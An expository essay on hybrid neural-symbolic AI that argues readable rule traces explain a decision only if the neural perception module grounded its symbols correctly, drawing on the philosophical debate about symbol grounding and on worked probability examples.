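# Symbol grounding and opacity in hybrid neural-symbolic AI

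## How a neural network and readable rules are combined

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which draw conclusions from explicit rules. In one common layout, a network turns raw input such as a photograph into a few named symbols, and written rules then derive a decision from them. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 on symbolic ways of explaining deep networks, and classes 123 of them (45 percent) as hybrids, meaning that symbolic reasoning is part of how the system computes its answer.

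In other layouts, for example, a language model may write a mathematical proof that a proof checker then verifies, so the rules apply to material that is already formal. The perception-to-rules layout differs because it takes in raw sensory data and produces a readable justification.

### Networks, symbols and rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. To train one, engineers feed it an input and compute the loss, a number that measures how far its answer is from the right one. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the network may identify digits in scans of handwriting, or traffic lights in street scenes, with high accuracy, even though nobody has written down how it should do so.

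That makes the result hard to read. As Stan and colleagues explain, what a network has learned is spread across many weights, and its layers apply one nonlinear step after another, so the effect of a change in one place depends on what happens elsewhere. A network can also rely on a correlation that predicts well but means nothing to the person who needs the explanation. An engineer could print out every weight, but the printout would not help a driver understand why the car braked. A system is opaque in this sense when a person cannot know or follow the steps that matter to how it reached a result, even if every weight is on file.

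A symbol, which many papers call a "concept", is a named discrete variable. For example, the symbol red_light is either true or false, and a symbol for a handwritten digit takes one of ten values. A logical rule links symbols. In the notation of logic programming, a rule has a head and a body, and the head holds whenever everything in the body holds. The rule `stop :- red_light` therefore means "stop if there is a red light". Anyone who knows the traffic code can check this rule, object to it, add an exception, or work out by hand what follows from it in a new case. The expert systems of the 1970s used such rules, and MYCIN, a medical one, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. However, these systems had no way to start from pixels.

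Stan and colleagues caution that symbolic form alone does not guarantee that people will understand a rule, because its length and the naming of its parts also matter. A rule with four hundred conditions is symbolic but too long to follow. Renaming red_light to v17 would not change what a rule computes, but people would learn almost nothing from reading it.

### One image through a driving system

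*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) uses a small driving task as its running example. The task is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images labeled with the correct driving action.

A dashcam image enters the perception module, the neural network that maps raw input to symbols. The module outputs a probability of 0.9 that red_light is true, 0.2 that pedestrian is true and 0.1 that green_light is true. It passes these probabilities to the rule layer, the explicit logic that derives the output. The layer's only rule is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The symbol green_light does not occur in this rule, so its value does not affect the output.

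The rule deals in true and false, while the perception module supplies probabilities. To connect the two, the system considers every combination of symbol values, computes how probable each one is, and checks which output the rule gives for it. If the symbols are independent of each other, the probability of a combination is a simple product:

| red_light | pedestrian | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
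| true | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.92. The car may go only when both symbols are false, so a shorter calculation is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

Assuming that the symbols are independent affects the result. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress that independence is a modelling choice and that other hybrids let symbols depend on one another. If the two symbols had the same probabilities but were dependent, the probability of "stop" could be anywhere from 0.90 (if pedestrians appear only where there is also a red light) to 1.00 (if at least one of the two is always there).

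The general formula follows the table. Write x for the input, c for one complete assignment of values to the symbols, y for an output and K for the rules. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), with the sum running over every assignment c that entails y under K.

The probability of an output is the total probability of all the symbol assignments that lead to it. (Marconato and colleagues also include a normalising constant, which equals 1 here because the rules fix exactly one output for each assignment.) Three yes-or-no symbols have 8 assignments and thirty have more than a billion, so practical systems first compile the rules into a compact circuit that gives the same total without listing every assignment.

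Someone who asks why the car stopped can read the trace, which a bare network does not offer. It shows red_light at 0.9, the rule that applies to it, and "stop" at 0.92. The reader can also calculate exactly how a different input would change the result. Setting red_light to false lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.2, while setting only pedestrian to false lowers it to 0.9. The red light therefore accounts for nearly all of the decision, and anyone can verify this by hand. However, the trace does not show where the 0.9 for red_light came from.

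### Four designs

The best-known system that works this way is DeepProbLog, a programming language that adds neural networks to probabilistic logic. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a two-line program that adds handwritten digits. The first line declares a network that maps an image to a digit, and the second defines the sum. In the paper's example, the program is given an image of a 0 and an image of a 1 and asked whether they add up to 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". Two assignments yield the sum 1 (0 + 1 and 1 + 0), so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

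Semantic loss uses the same kind of sum during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn the rules into a penalty added to the ordinary loss. The penalty is proportional to the negative logarithm of the total probability the network gives to assignments that satisfy the rules. With the driving numbers above, it is about 0.08 if the right answer was "stop" and about 2.5 if it was "go". On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, adding the rule that exactly one digit is correct for each image raised a plain network's accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. After training, however, the network computes its output without using the rules.

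Logic Tensor Networks replace probabilities with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, an approach known as fuzzy logic. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) translates "and", "or" and "not" into arithmetic, so that training can raise the whole formula's degree of truth. Under the common product version, "pedestrian or red light" gets the value 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92. This matches the earlier figure but is now a degree of truth. A version that takes the larger of the two values would give 0.9. When the system runs, it picks the most probable symbols and then the output that best satisfies the rules.

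Abductive learning uses known outputs to correct the symbols a network predicts. In *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), a network abstracts symbols from data, and logical abduction, which reasons from a result to its possible causes, operates on them. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes a training loop in which the network predicts symbols and the logic checks whether they entail the known output. If they don't, the logic revises them until they do, and the network trains on the revised symbols. Suppose the network found neither a pedestrian nor a red light in an image whose correct output is "stop". Adding either symbol would give the correct output, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* notes that a wrong choice gives the network false training targets, which later rounds can reinforce.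 At run time, the system predicts symbols and applies the rules to them.

Unlike semantic loss, DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning still use the rules when the system runs. This difference is decisive for explanation, because only a system that uses rules to compute its output can provide a true rule trace, which lets a person inspect how the symbols led to that output. A network trained with semantic loss may output "stop" together with a matching red_light, but no rule connects the two when the network runs, and they may not match on unfamiliar images.

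### Training on outputs alone

Training labels usually cover only the output. The dashcam images, for example, are labelled "stop" or "go". Labelling the symbols too would require a person to mark every pedestrian and every light in every image, which is expensive. Some methods do this, among them concept bottleneck models, which learn human-named concepts from human labels. Much of the appeal of the four designs is that they don't need symbol labels. Manhaeve and colleagues state that their digit classifier never trains on labels for individual digits, because each pair of images is labelled only with its sum. The symbols are latent variables, quantities learned only indirectly, through training on the output.

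The rules determine how much an output label narrows down the possible symbols. A "go" label determines both symbols, because the rule permits "go" only when both are false. A "stop" label is consistent with the other three rows of the table. In the digit task, a sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, while a sum of 9 could come from ten different pairs.

A single training step on the driving image shows this. The label is "stop", and training makes that output more probable. The probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), where r is the value of red_light and p the value of pedestrian. A small increase in r raises this probability by 0.8 times the increase, and a small increase in p raises it by 0.1 times. The step therefore pushes both values up, but pushes red_light eight times as hard because its value was already higher. This ratio depends only on the current values of r and p, so if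 the image contained a pedestrian and no red light but the network gave the same values, the label and the push would be the same.

### What proponents promise

Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), one of the field's founders, makes the broadest case in *Neurosymbolic AI*. He writes that the field must eventually deliver safety through verifiable descriptions of network modules, and user trust through explainability. His preferred method is to extract rules from a trained network, reason about them, and feed the results back into training. He discusses systems with separate neural and symbolic parts as a further possibility, so what he says about safety and trust applies only partly to the driving pipeline. His method also includes an error measure, called fidelity, for how closely the extracted rules match the network's behaviour. A rule layer written in advance does not itself need this measure,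 because the system runs those rules directly.

According to Stan and colleagues, hybrids aim to make explanations intrinsic, meaning that the reasoning trace is part of the computation, whereas other methods reconstruct a rationale afterwards. They also connect these traces to legal duties, including the EU AI Act's transparency and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, likewise distinguish methods that constrain an output by rules from methods that produce a plausible explanation afterwards, and argue that symbolic components can make AI more explainable.

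Much of the case for hybrid methods rests on transparency, because they are often less accurate than purely neural ones. Delvecchio and colleagues compared seven hybrid methods with purely neural competitors from 2020 to 2024. Five of the seven scored lower, by 3.7 to 20 points on the measure used for each task. People who accept a loss of that size presumably want the explanations or the guarantee that outputs follow the rules.

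The more careful proponents call hybrids interpretable only under certain conditions. Marra and colleagues regard them as typically "interpretable by design" if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. They add that a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not by itself explain how the network produced its symbols. Marconato and colleagues count interpretability among the main benefits of these systems and say that it depends on appropriate grounding, the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. Badreddine and colleagues had already named grounding as a main challenge for the field.

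The argument considered here is that readable rules explain a hybrid system's decision only if the neural network assigned the symbols correctly, and that the rules cannot establish whether it did. If this is right, the opacity of neural networks has only moved to the perception step.

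## What it takes for a symbol to have a meaning

Whether a network has assigned `red_light` correctly depends on what `red_light` stands for, which the rule `stop :- red_light` does not specify. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for decades about how a symbol inside a machine comes to stand for anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the question its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about theories of the human mind, but the answer he sketched combined a neural network with symbols.

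### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad criticized the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, as a computer program does. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer's memory, with explicit rules for combining them. The rules are themselves made of tokens, and they operate on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. Some tokens are atomic and others are strings of atomic ones. Finally, a person can interpret the whole system consistently as being about something.

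A thermostat does not meet this definition because, although it behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no token for that rule. The driving rule meets the definition because an engineer wrote it down, a program applies it by matching tokens, and it can combine with other rules. But the program only matches tokens, so it would derive "stop" from red_light even if traffic lights did not exist.

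Harnad argued that such manipulation does not amount to understanding by retelling the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a program answers written Chinese so well that nobody could tell its replies from a native speaker's, even after a lifetime of testing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines running this program by hand. He receives Chinese characters, looks up what to do with characters of that shape, and hands back other characters. His replies are as good as the program's because he takes the same steps, but he does not understand the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer taking those steps would not understand it either.

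A well-known objection is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Harnad (2003), in an encyclopedia article also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, sides with Searle and says this objection merely restates the claim in dispute. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, disagrees, arguing that what is true of the man does not have to be true of the system. In his view, the Chinese Room leaves researchers to explain how a system could understand when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

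Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. A person who tries to learn the language from it alone goes from one string of unknown characters to the next and never finds out what any of them means. Someone who already speaks another language might still manage to learn Chinese this way, though it would be very hard, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts using a language they already knew and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and a purely symbolic program is in that position. People can read meaning into its tokens, but that meaning is "parasitic" on the meanings in their heads. Harnad wanted to know how meaning could be intrinsic to the system.

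The outside help can be small. The essay *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* imagines a complete encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is nearly useless on its own, but one short text in both Linear A and English would make it readable, though only to people who already understand English.

### Harnad's own hybrid

The usual reply in 1990 was that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Many who held this view thought of the mind as a self-contained symbolic module, with the senses as peripheral devices. Harnad objected that this "trivializes" the problem. He argued that most of the difficulty lies in picking out the things that symbols refer to, and that explaining how a system does this comes close to explaining cognition itself. Someone makes the same mistake if they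 call a driving system transparent because its rules are readable and think of its neural network as a kind of camera.

Harnad's alternative starts from two abilities. To discriminate is to judge whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how different they are. To identify is to give one response, usually a name, to a whole class of inputs, treating them as equivalent. A person can discriminate without identifying. Someone who has never heard of horses or mules can still see that a horse and a mule differ, and can say which of them a third animal resembles more.

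Harnad proposed that discrimination uses iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs. Overlaying two icons shows how much they differ. This comparison does not work for identification, because there are far too many icons and they blend into one another, so overlap alone cannot show the boundary between horses and mules. Identification needs a categorical representation, which is the output of a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things people might confuse with them.

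The quality of such a detector therefore depends on which things it has to tell apart. Neck length separates horses from giraffes but not from mules. A detector that responds to any bright red patch will separate red traffic lights from green ones, but it will also respond to brake lights. Likewise, a hybrid AI system can tell images apart well enough to give correct outputs without identifying the things its symbols name, an error called a reasoning shortcut.

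A name attached to such a detector is an elementary symbol, and further symbols can be built from it. Harnad's example is "zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes". A person who could identify horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight from this definition alone, because "zebra" inherits the grounding of its parts. It also inherits their errors. If the detector for "horse" also responded to cows, a striped cow would count as a zebra, and the error would not be visible in the definition.

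Harnad expected the detectors to be neural networks. A network would receive icons and feedback on their names, and would adjust its weights until it named them correctly. The result looks a lot like the driving system, in that a learned network turns sensory input into named symbols and a symbolic part combines them. But Harnad's network gets feedback on the names themselves, while DeepProbLog and abductive learning usually get it only on the final output.

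Harnad also denied that his system would have an autonomous symbolic module. In an ordinary computer, software treats its tokens the same way whatever they are connected to. In his proposal, how the system handled a symbol would depend on the icons and detectors behind it as well as on the token's arbitrary shape, so nobody could run the symbolic part alone. The driving system's rule layer can run alone, because an engineer could type in values for red_light and pedestrian and get the same outputs as if the values had come from a camera. DeepProbLog links its neural and symbolic parts more closely, but only during training.

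It would therefore be wrong to cite Harnad as endorsing this layout. However, he offered only a sketch, and he knew of no formal analysis of the kind of system he had in mind. People can check the driving rules by hand because the rules work independently of the network. Harnad's version would have no autonomous symbolic part, so it would lose this advantage for explanation.

### Who may supply the meaning?

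Harnad proposed judging a system by whether it meets the definition of a symbol system and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Later researchers disagreed about how much help people may give such a system.

Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) sets the strictest standard, the zero semantical commitment condition. To solve the problem, a system must work out the meanings of its symbols from scratch. Its designers may give it sensors, computing power and learning procedures, but they may not build in any meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings later. The paper reviews eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and finds that all of them break this condition.

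Taddeo and Floridi argue against Harnad using an imaginary machine, PERC, which has a camera and a neural network and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If people train the network on examples they have selected and correct its answers, the category comes from those people. If the network looks for patterns without corrections, people still build in its biases and afterwards check whether the patterns make sense. They also ask how a machine that represents all horses by one white horse could determine that the four legs matter and the whiteness does not. This question matters to engineers as well as philosophers, because a network can rely on the whiteness and still do well on its training images.

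The driving system fails the condition because engineers chose its symbols and wrote its rule. Taddeo and Floridi say that strategies that fail the condition may still work well in practice.

Müller argues that no system could meet the condition. Symbols have meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use them, and he thinks this requires a system with goals, which the condition seems to forbid anyone to give it. He applies this to the solution that Taddeo and Floridi, who proposed the condition, put forward in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). In their solution, a robot's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that correlate with its actions, such as following a wall. If the robot has goals, Müller says, someone gave them to it and the condition is broken. If it has none, he argues, it no more uses symbols than a sunflower does when it turns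 towards the sun.

Luc Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, also wants the meanings to come from the machine, but he believes robots have already done this. He excludes Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid, because its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant. He also excludes systems that learn from labelled examples, since people choose the examples and supply the words.

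His evidence is a guessing game about colours. Two robots face a table with several colour samples. One, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a colour category that covers only that sample. If it has no such category, it creates one. It then says its word for the category, or makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado", if it has none. The hearer looks up the word in its own vocabulary and points to the sample that fits. If the speaker picked that sample, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used. Populations of 20 agents that start with no words or categories end up with a shared vocabulary and similar categories, and almost always succeed at the game.

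Müller asks for whom this is a success. The programmers defined what counts as winning and set up the robots accordingly, and inside each robot a program still manipulates tokens by their shape. In his terms, Steels has an answer to the "easy" problem of reproducing the role meaning plays in behaviour, but does not address the "hard" problem of how anything physical comes to mean something. Müller suspects that the hard problem cannot be separated from the problem of consciousness, and thinks researchers should work on the easy one.

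Cangelosi (2011), in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepts part of Steels's claim. He sees a lot of progress on how an agent links symbols to things and how a group comes to share those symbols, but much less on how an agent develops relations between symbols, such as grammar, which designers often build in. Hybrid AI systems with written rules avoid this last problem because people supply the relations.

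Roboticists also work on a narrower engineering task called anchoring, keeping a symbol connected to the sensor data from one particular object. A delivery robot whose plan mentions parcel_7 has to find that parcel in its camera image and keep track of it when someone moves it or closes a door in front of it. Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti reviewed this work in 2003. Anchoring can succeed without solving the philosophical problem, because designers may decide in advance what counts as a parcel. Taddeo and Floridi treat anchoring as a separate debate for their purposes.

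### Language models and borrowed meaning

Large language models have revived the dispute. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that these models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. People who write that snow is white have usually seen snow, or rely on others who have. A model learns from large amounts of such writing, so it can produce true statements about snow by relying on connections that other people made. The paper describes this using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Its diagram has an arrow from people to the world, representing experience, but no such arrow for the model.

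Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a model's internal states could have meaning through their relations to one another. Floridi and colleagues answer that human concepts also have such relations, but depend on experience as well.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more optimistic. They call the issue the "vector grounding problem", after the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models compute with. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider referential grounding, the ability to pick out particular things in the world, to be central. According to Floridi and colleagues, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models might achieve it when people's feedback on answers gives a model's internal states a function that involves the world, or in limited domains even through training on text alone. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such link still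 depends on what people wrote, and they make much the same objection to experiments that look for grounding inside the models.

Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to models that process images. They say a digital photograph is itself a representation that people made with a device, so learning to match words to photographs does not put a model in contact with the world. This goes further than Harnad, who saw no difficulty in how an icon connects to its object, because the connection is simply causal. A dashcam image is also causally connected to the street. If Floridi and colleagues are right, no perception module that works from camera images has grounded symbols, however accurate it is. Their position therefore does not help distinguish a network that recognises red lights from one that confuses them with shop signs.

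But the same paper's definition of a sound answer doesn't require a model to have any grounding of its own. Floridi and colleagues count a model's answer as sound if a well-informed person could have used reliable sources to reach every claim people would take the answer to make. This standard concerns only whether the answer, as people read it, agrees with what people have good reason to believe.

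### Names that promise too much

People interpret a symbol by its name, which can mislead them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 about such "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott wrote that this begs the question of whether the program understands anything, and is most likely to mislead the researcher. Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks, which researchers tend to name after the skill they hope to measure.

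McDermott also proposed a test, which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in the essay *Truly Part of You*. Programs of the time stored a fact such as "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two tokens, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott told programmers to replace a descriptive name with a meaningless one, such as G1073, and see whether they still admired the result. Yudkowsky goes further and replaces every name. Nobody could then tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, and the program could not restore the original names.

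The driving system's rule has two lines, `stop :- red_light` and `stop :- pedestrian`. If we keep the name `stop` but replace the other two names with G1 and G2, the lines become `stop :- G1` and `stop :- G2`. A reader can still see that either symbol is enough to stop the car, but cannot tell which one means a pedestrian, because the two lines have the same form. The lines would also look the same if G1 stood for a fallen tree.

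Some rules do better on the test. Suppose the ten digits in the digit-adding program lose their names while the sums keep theirs. A reader who finds that G4 plus G4 makes 14 knows that the rules treat G4 as a 7, and can recover the other nine names in the same way. But the rules don't show which images lead the network to output G4. It might do so for images of a 2.

In McDermott's example, HAPPINESS had only its name to give it meaning, whereas in a hybrid system a trained network turns red_light on for some images and not for others. Reading the rule would not show whether the name red_light is justified. But even if the symbol were renamed G1, a person could look at the images for which the network turns it on and try to work out what they have in common. If they are all the images with a red light and no others, the name red_light is justified. If they include brake lights and shop signs,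 it is a wishful mnemonic.

### Two questions under one word

Much of this debate concerns whether a symbol means anything to the system that uses it. "Grounding" can also have a more modest sense, that a symbol matches what a human reader takes its name to mean. In this sense, red_light is grounded if it is true when there is a red light and false when there isn't. A symbol can be grounded in either sense without being grounded in the other.

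Harnad points out that the numerals in a desk calculator mean nothing to the calculator, yet a person who reads "12" on the display can safely take it to mean twelve. Similarly, a perception module might set red_light to true for exactly those images that contain a red light, while the system understands no more than the calculator does. Even if Searle and Floridi are right that the system has no meanings of its own, a reader could still learn something true about the street from the trace "red light, therefore stop".

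The opposite case could arise with Steels's robots. Suppose he is right that "wabado" means something to them, and that it covers both green and blue. An engineer watches a few games in which they happen to use it only for green samples, and sets up the log to print "green" whenever a robot says "wabado". The word has a meaning for the robots and they use it consistently, but anyone who relies on the log will be wrong whenever the sample is blue.

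The argument that opacity moves to the perception step depends only on whether a symbol matches what the reader takes it to mean. If the network turned red_light on because of a shop sign, then the explanation "the car stopped because there was a red light" is false, regardless of how much the system understands. The argument therefore does not depend on resolving the Chinese Room debate or on whether machines can have meanings of their own.

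The two questions may be connected in practice, if a system without real understanding will sooner or later get its symbols wrong. Floridi and colleagues argue something similar about language models, whose false statements they consider an unavoidable result of borrowed meaning. But this is a prediction about errors, which people can look for by comparing the symbols with the images.

A symbol's meaning can also match one reader's understanding more closely than another's. The engineer who wrote the driving rule presumably meant a red light that applies to the car's own lane, but someone reading the trace may think of any red light in view. Steels notes that no two people connect words to things in exactly the same way, and that they correct each other through use. If one person asks for the wine and gets the vinegar, both learn something about telling the bottles apart. His robots can correct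 each other because the hearer points at a sample, which shows how it interpreted the word. A driving system that learns only from the labels "stop" and "go" gets no such correction, because those labels do not pick out anything in the image.

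## The argument that opacity moves to the perception step

If a network can mistake a shop sign for a red light, some of the system's traces will be false. How much this weakens the case for readable rules depends on what makes a system opaque and what people can reasonably expect from an explanation.

### What makes a system opaque

Many philosophers of computing start from a definition devised for computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. What counts as relevant varies. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need to see a step before accepting the theorem,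 even though another finds that step too trivial to write down.

The definition is relative to a person and a time, so a process can be opaque to a passenger but not to an engineer, or opaque this year but not next. It is also strict, because one missing element is enough to make a process opaque.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), treats transparency as the opposite of opacity and divides it into three forms that can occur separately. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns input into output. Structural transparency means knowing how the program's code produces that result. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with that machine and that data. Balloon-borne telescopes need run transparency because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics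 and corrupt the data, which an engineer would not discover by studying the code.

Creel applies these distinctions to neural networks. An engineer with the weights and an image could in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron and predict the classification, but would still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency. She also denies that speed is the main obstacle. Humphreys had suggested in 2004 that slowing a computation down enough for a person to examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies that for a complex program this could take longer than a lifetime, and that even a complete check might not show how the steps work together.

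In the driving system, the rule layer is functionally transparent because anyone can read its algorithm, `stop :- red_light`. The trace adds run transparency for that layer by recording which symbol values went in during a given run. The perception module has neither kind of transparency in a useful form. Its weights are available, but nobody can state the rule it uses to turn pixels into a value for `red_light`.

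### What an explanation requires

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, described an explanation as a derivation in which a sentence describing the event being explained follows from particular facts and general laws. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury, which drops. Then the mercury warms and rises because it expands much more than glass does. Anyone who knows these facts and the laws of heat expansion can deduce both movements.

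Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a correct explanation of an event. The event must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and the premises must be true. They considered asking only that the available evidence strongly support the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation for some years and stop being one when new evidence came in. They thought it more sensible to conclude that such an account had never been correct, even if people once had good reason to believe it.

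The driving trace has the same form. The particular fact is that there was a red light, the general statement is that the car stops whenever there is one, and it follows that the car stopped. The general statement is a traffic rule, but it can serve in place of a law of nature because the program applies it every time. If the camera recorded a shop sign instead of a red light, the particular fact is false and the trace does not explain why the car stopped, however high the value of red_light.

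Hempel and Oppenheim also held that a full explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known its premises beforehand. A practical test of an explanation is therefore whether it lets people predict what the system does. A person who believes that the car stops for red lights and pedestrians will expect it to drive past a shop sign, and will be surprised when it brakes.

Philosophers have since disputed much of this theory, and scientists often explain things with simplified models that are not strictly true. But the symbol red_light in a trace is not meant as a simplification. The argument about hybrid systems depends only on the claim that "the car stopped because there was a red light" is not an explanation if there was no red light.

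### The argument, premise by premise

1. The rule layer explains an output by deriving it from symbols and rules.
2. The derivation explains the case only if the symbols are true of the input.
3. The rule layer contains no evidence about whether they are.
4. The perception module, which assigned the symbols, is opaque.

Therefore, the explanation is conditional on correct grounding, and the system's opacity now lies in its perception step.

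Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the explanation depends on correct grounding. Premise 3 adds that studying the rules won't reveal whether the grounding is correct, and premise 4 adds that following the perception step won't either. If the perception module were fully transparent, the explanation would still depend on correct grounding, but people could check it.

Premise 3 needs a qualification, because rules can sometimes expose a mistake. If they banned a signal from being red and green at once, a trace with both values would have to be wrong. Passing such a check proves little, though, since a shop sign that sets red_light to true and leaves green_light false would pass it. In some tasks, the rules and the correct outputs together allow only one meaning for each symbol, and the premise is too strong for those tasks.

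Proponents of hybrid systems accept much of this. Marra and colleagues, who wrote up the discussions at a 2026 workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, grant premise 1 and come close to premise 4 by saying that a trace is faithful only to the symbolic computation. They point to other methods for studying how the network arrived at its symbols, such as looking for circuits inside it.

A similar argument appeared earlier in medical ethics. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, discuss tools meant to make an opaque algorithm transparent. Such a tool is a second program that displays which variables led to a diagnosis, for example as a heat map or a decision tree. Durán and Jongsma ask what reason a doctor has to believe the display. The second program may leave out variables that mattered, and it is itself opaque to the doctor, so the tool "displaces"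 the question of opacity from one program to another. Hybrid systems avoid part of this problem because their rule layer computes the output itself, but the inputs to that layer remain in doubt.

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded 191 studies on a five-step scale of explainability, based on whether people can read what passes between the neural and symbolic parts and whether they can follow the decision. They put 74 studies in the lowest class and 110 in the next one up, together 96 percent of the total. One system in the lowest class reasons by explicit rules over visual concepts such as colour and shape, but Zhang and Sheng marked it down because the concepts come from a network whose weights nobody can meaningfully inspect. The grades are their own judgement, and the survey includes many designs other than perception followed by rules, so it gives only a rough idea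 of how common this problem is. Still, they found the gain in explainability smaller than researchers had hoped.

### Wrong symbols and unexplained symbols

The argument is that the network may produce the wrong symbol, and that even when the symbol is right, there is no explanation of how the network produced it.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a well-known image classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Suppose a farm connects it to the rule "if there is a wolf, sound the alarm". When a husky walks through snow, the classifier outputs the symbol "wolf", and anyone who looks at the picture can see that this is wrong. When a wolf walks through snow, the symbol is right, the rule applies and the trace contains no false statement. But the alarm would also have sounded for a husky in the same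 place, so it did not depend on the animal being a wolf.

A good explanation therefore needs a symbol that is true of the single image being explained, but that is not sufficient. A correctly grounded symbol is true exactly when the thing it names is present, so "wolf" must also be false for the image of the husky in snow. If "wolf" met that standard on every image the farm's camera will ever take, engineers would still want to know how the network recognises wolves, but the lack of that account would no longer make any trace misleading.

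The complaints also call for different remedies. People can find wrong symbols by comparing them with the pictures, but they have to study the network itself, or at least vary the pictures systematically and watch what changes, to learn how it arrived at a correct symbol.

### Ten symbols at 97 percent

Even a low error rate matters if an explanation cites many symbols. Imagine a longer driving rule under which the car stops for any of ten hazards. An explanation of "stop" may need only one hazard, but an explanation of "go" has to cite the absence of all ten. If each cited value is right 97 percent of the time, and errors in one are independent of errors in the others, the probability that all ten are right is

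0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If each symbol is right 97 percent of the time and errors are independent, about one in four explanations with ten symbols would contain at least one false statement. With twenty symbols, only 54 percent of explanations would be free of error. For 97 percent of ten-symbol explanations to be free of error, each symbol would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time.

These figures assume that errors occur independently, which may not be true in real systems. If fog caused all the errors, they might all fall on the same images, and 97 percent of explanations would be free of error. If no two errors fell on the same image, the figure would drop to 70 percent.

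People who monitor only the outputs could miss many of these errors. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian still stops, so its output counts as correct, but its explanation is false. A system's decisions can therefore be much more accurate than its explanations.

### Guarantees with the same condition

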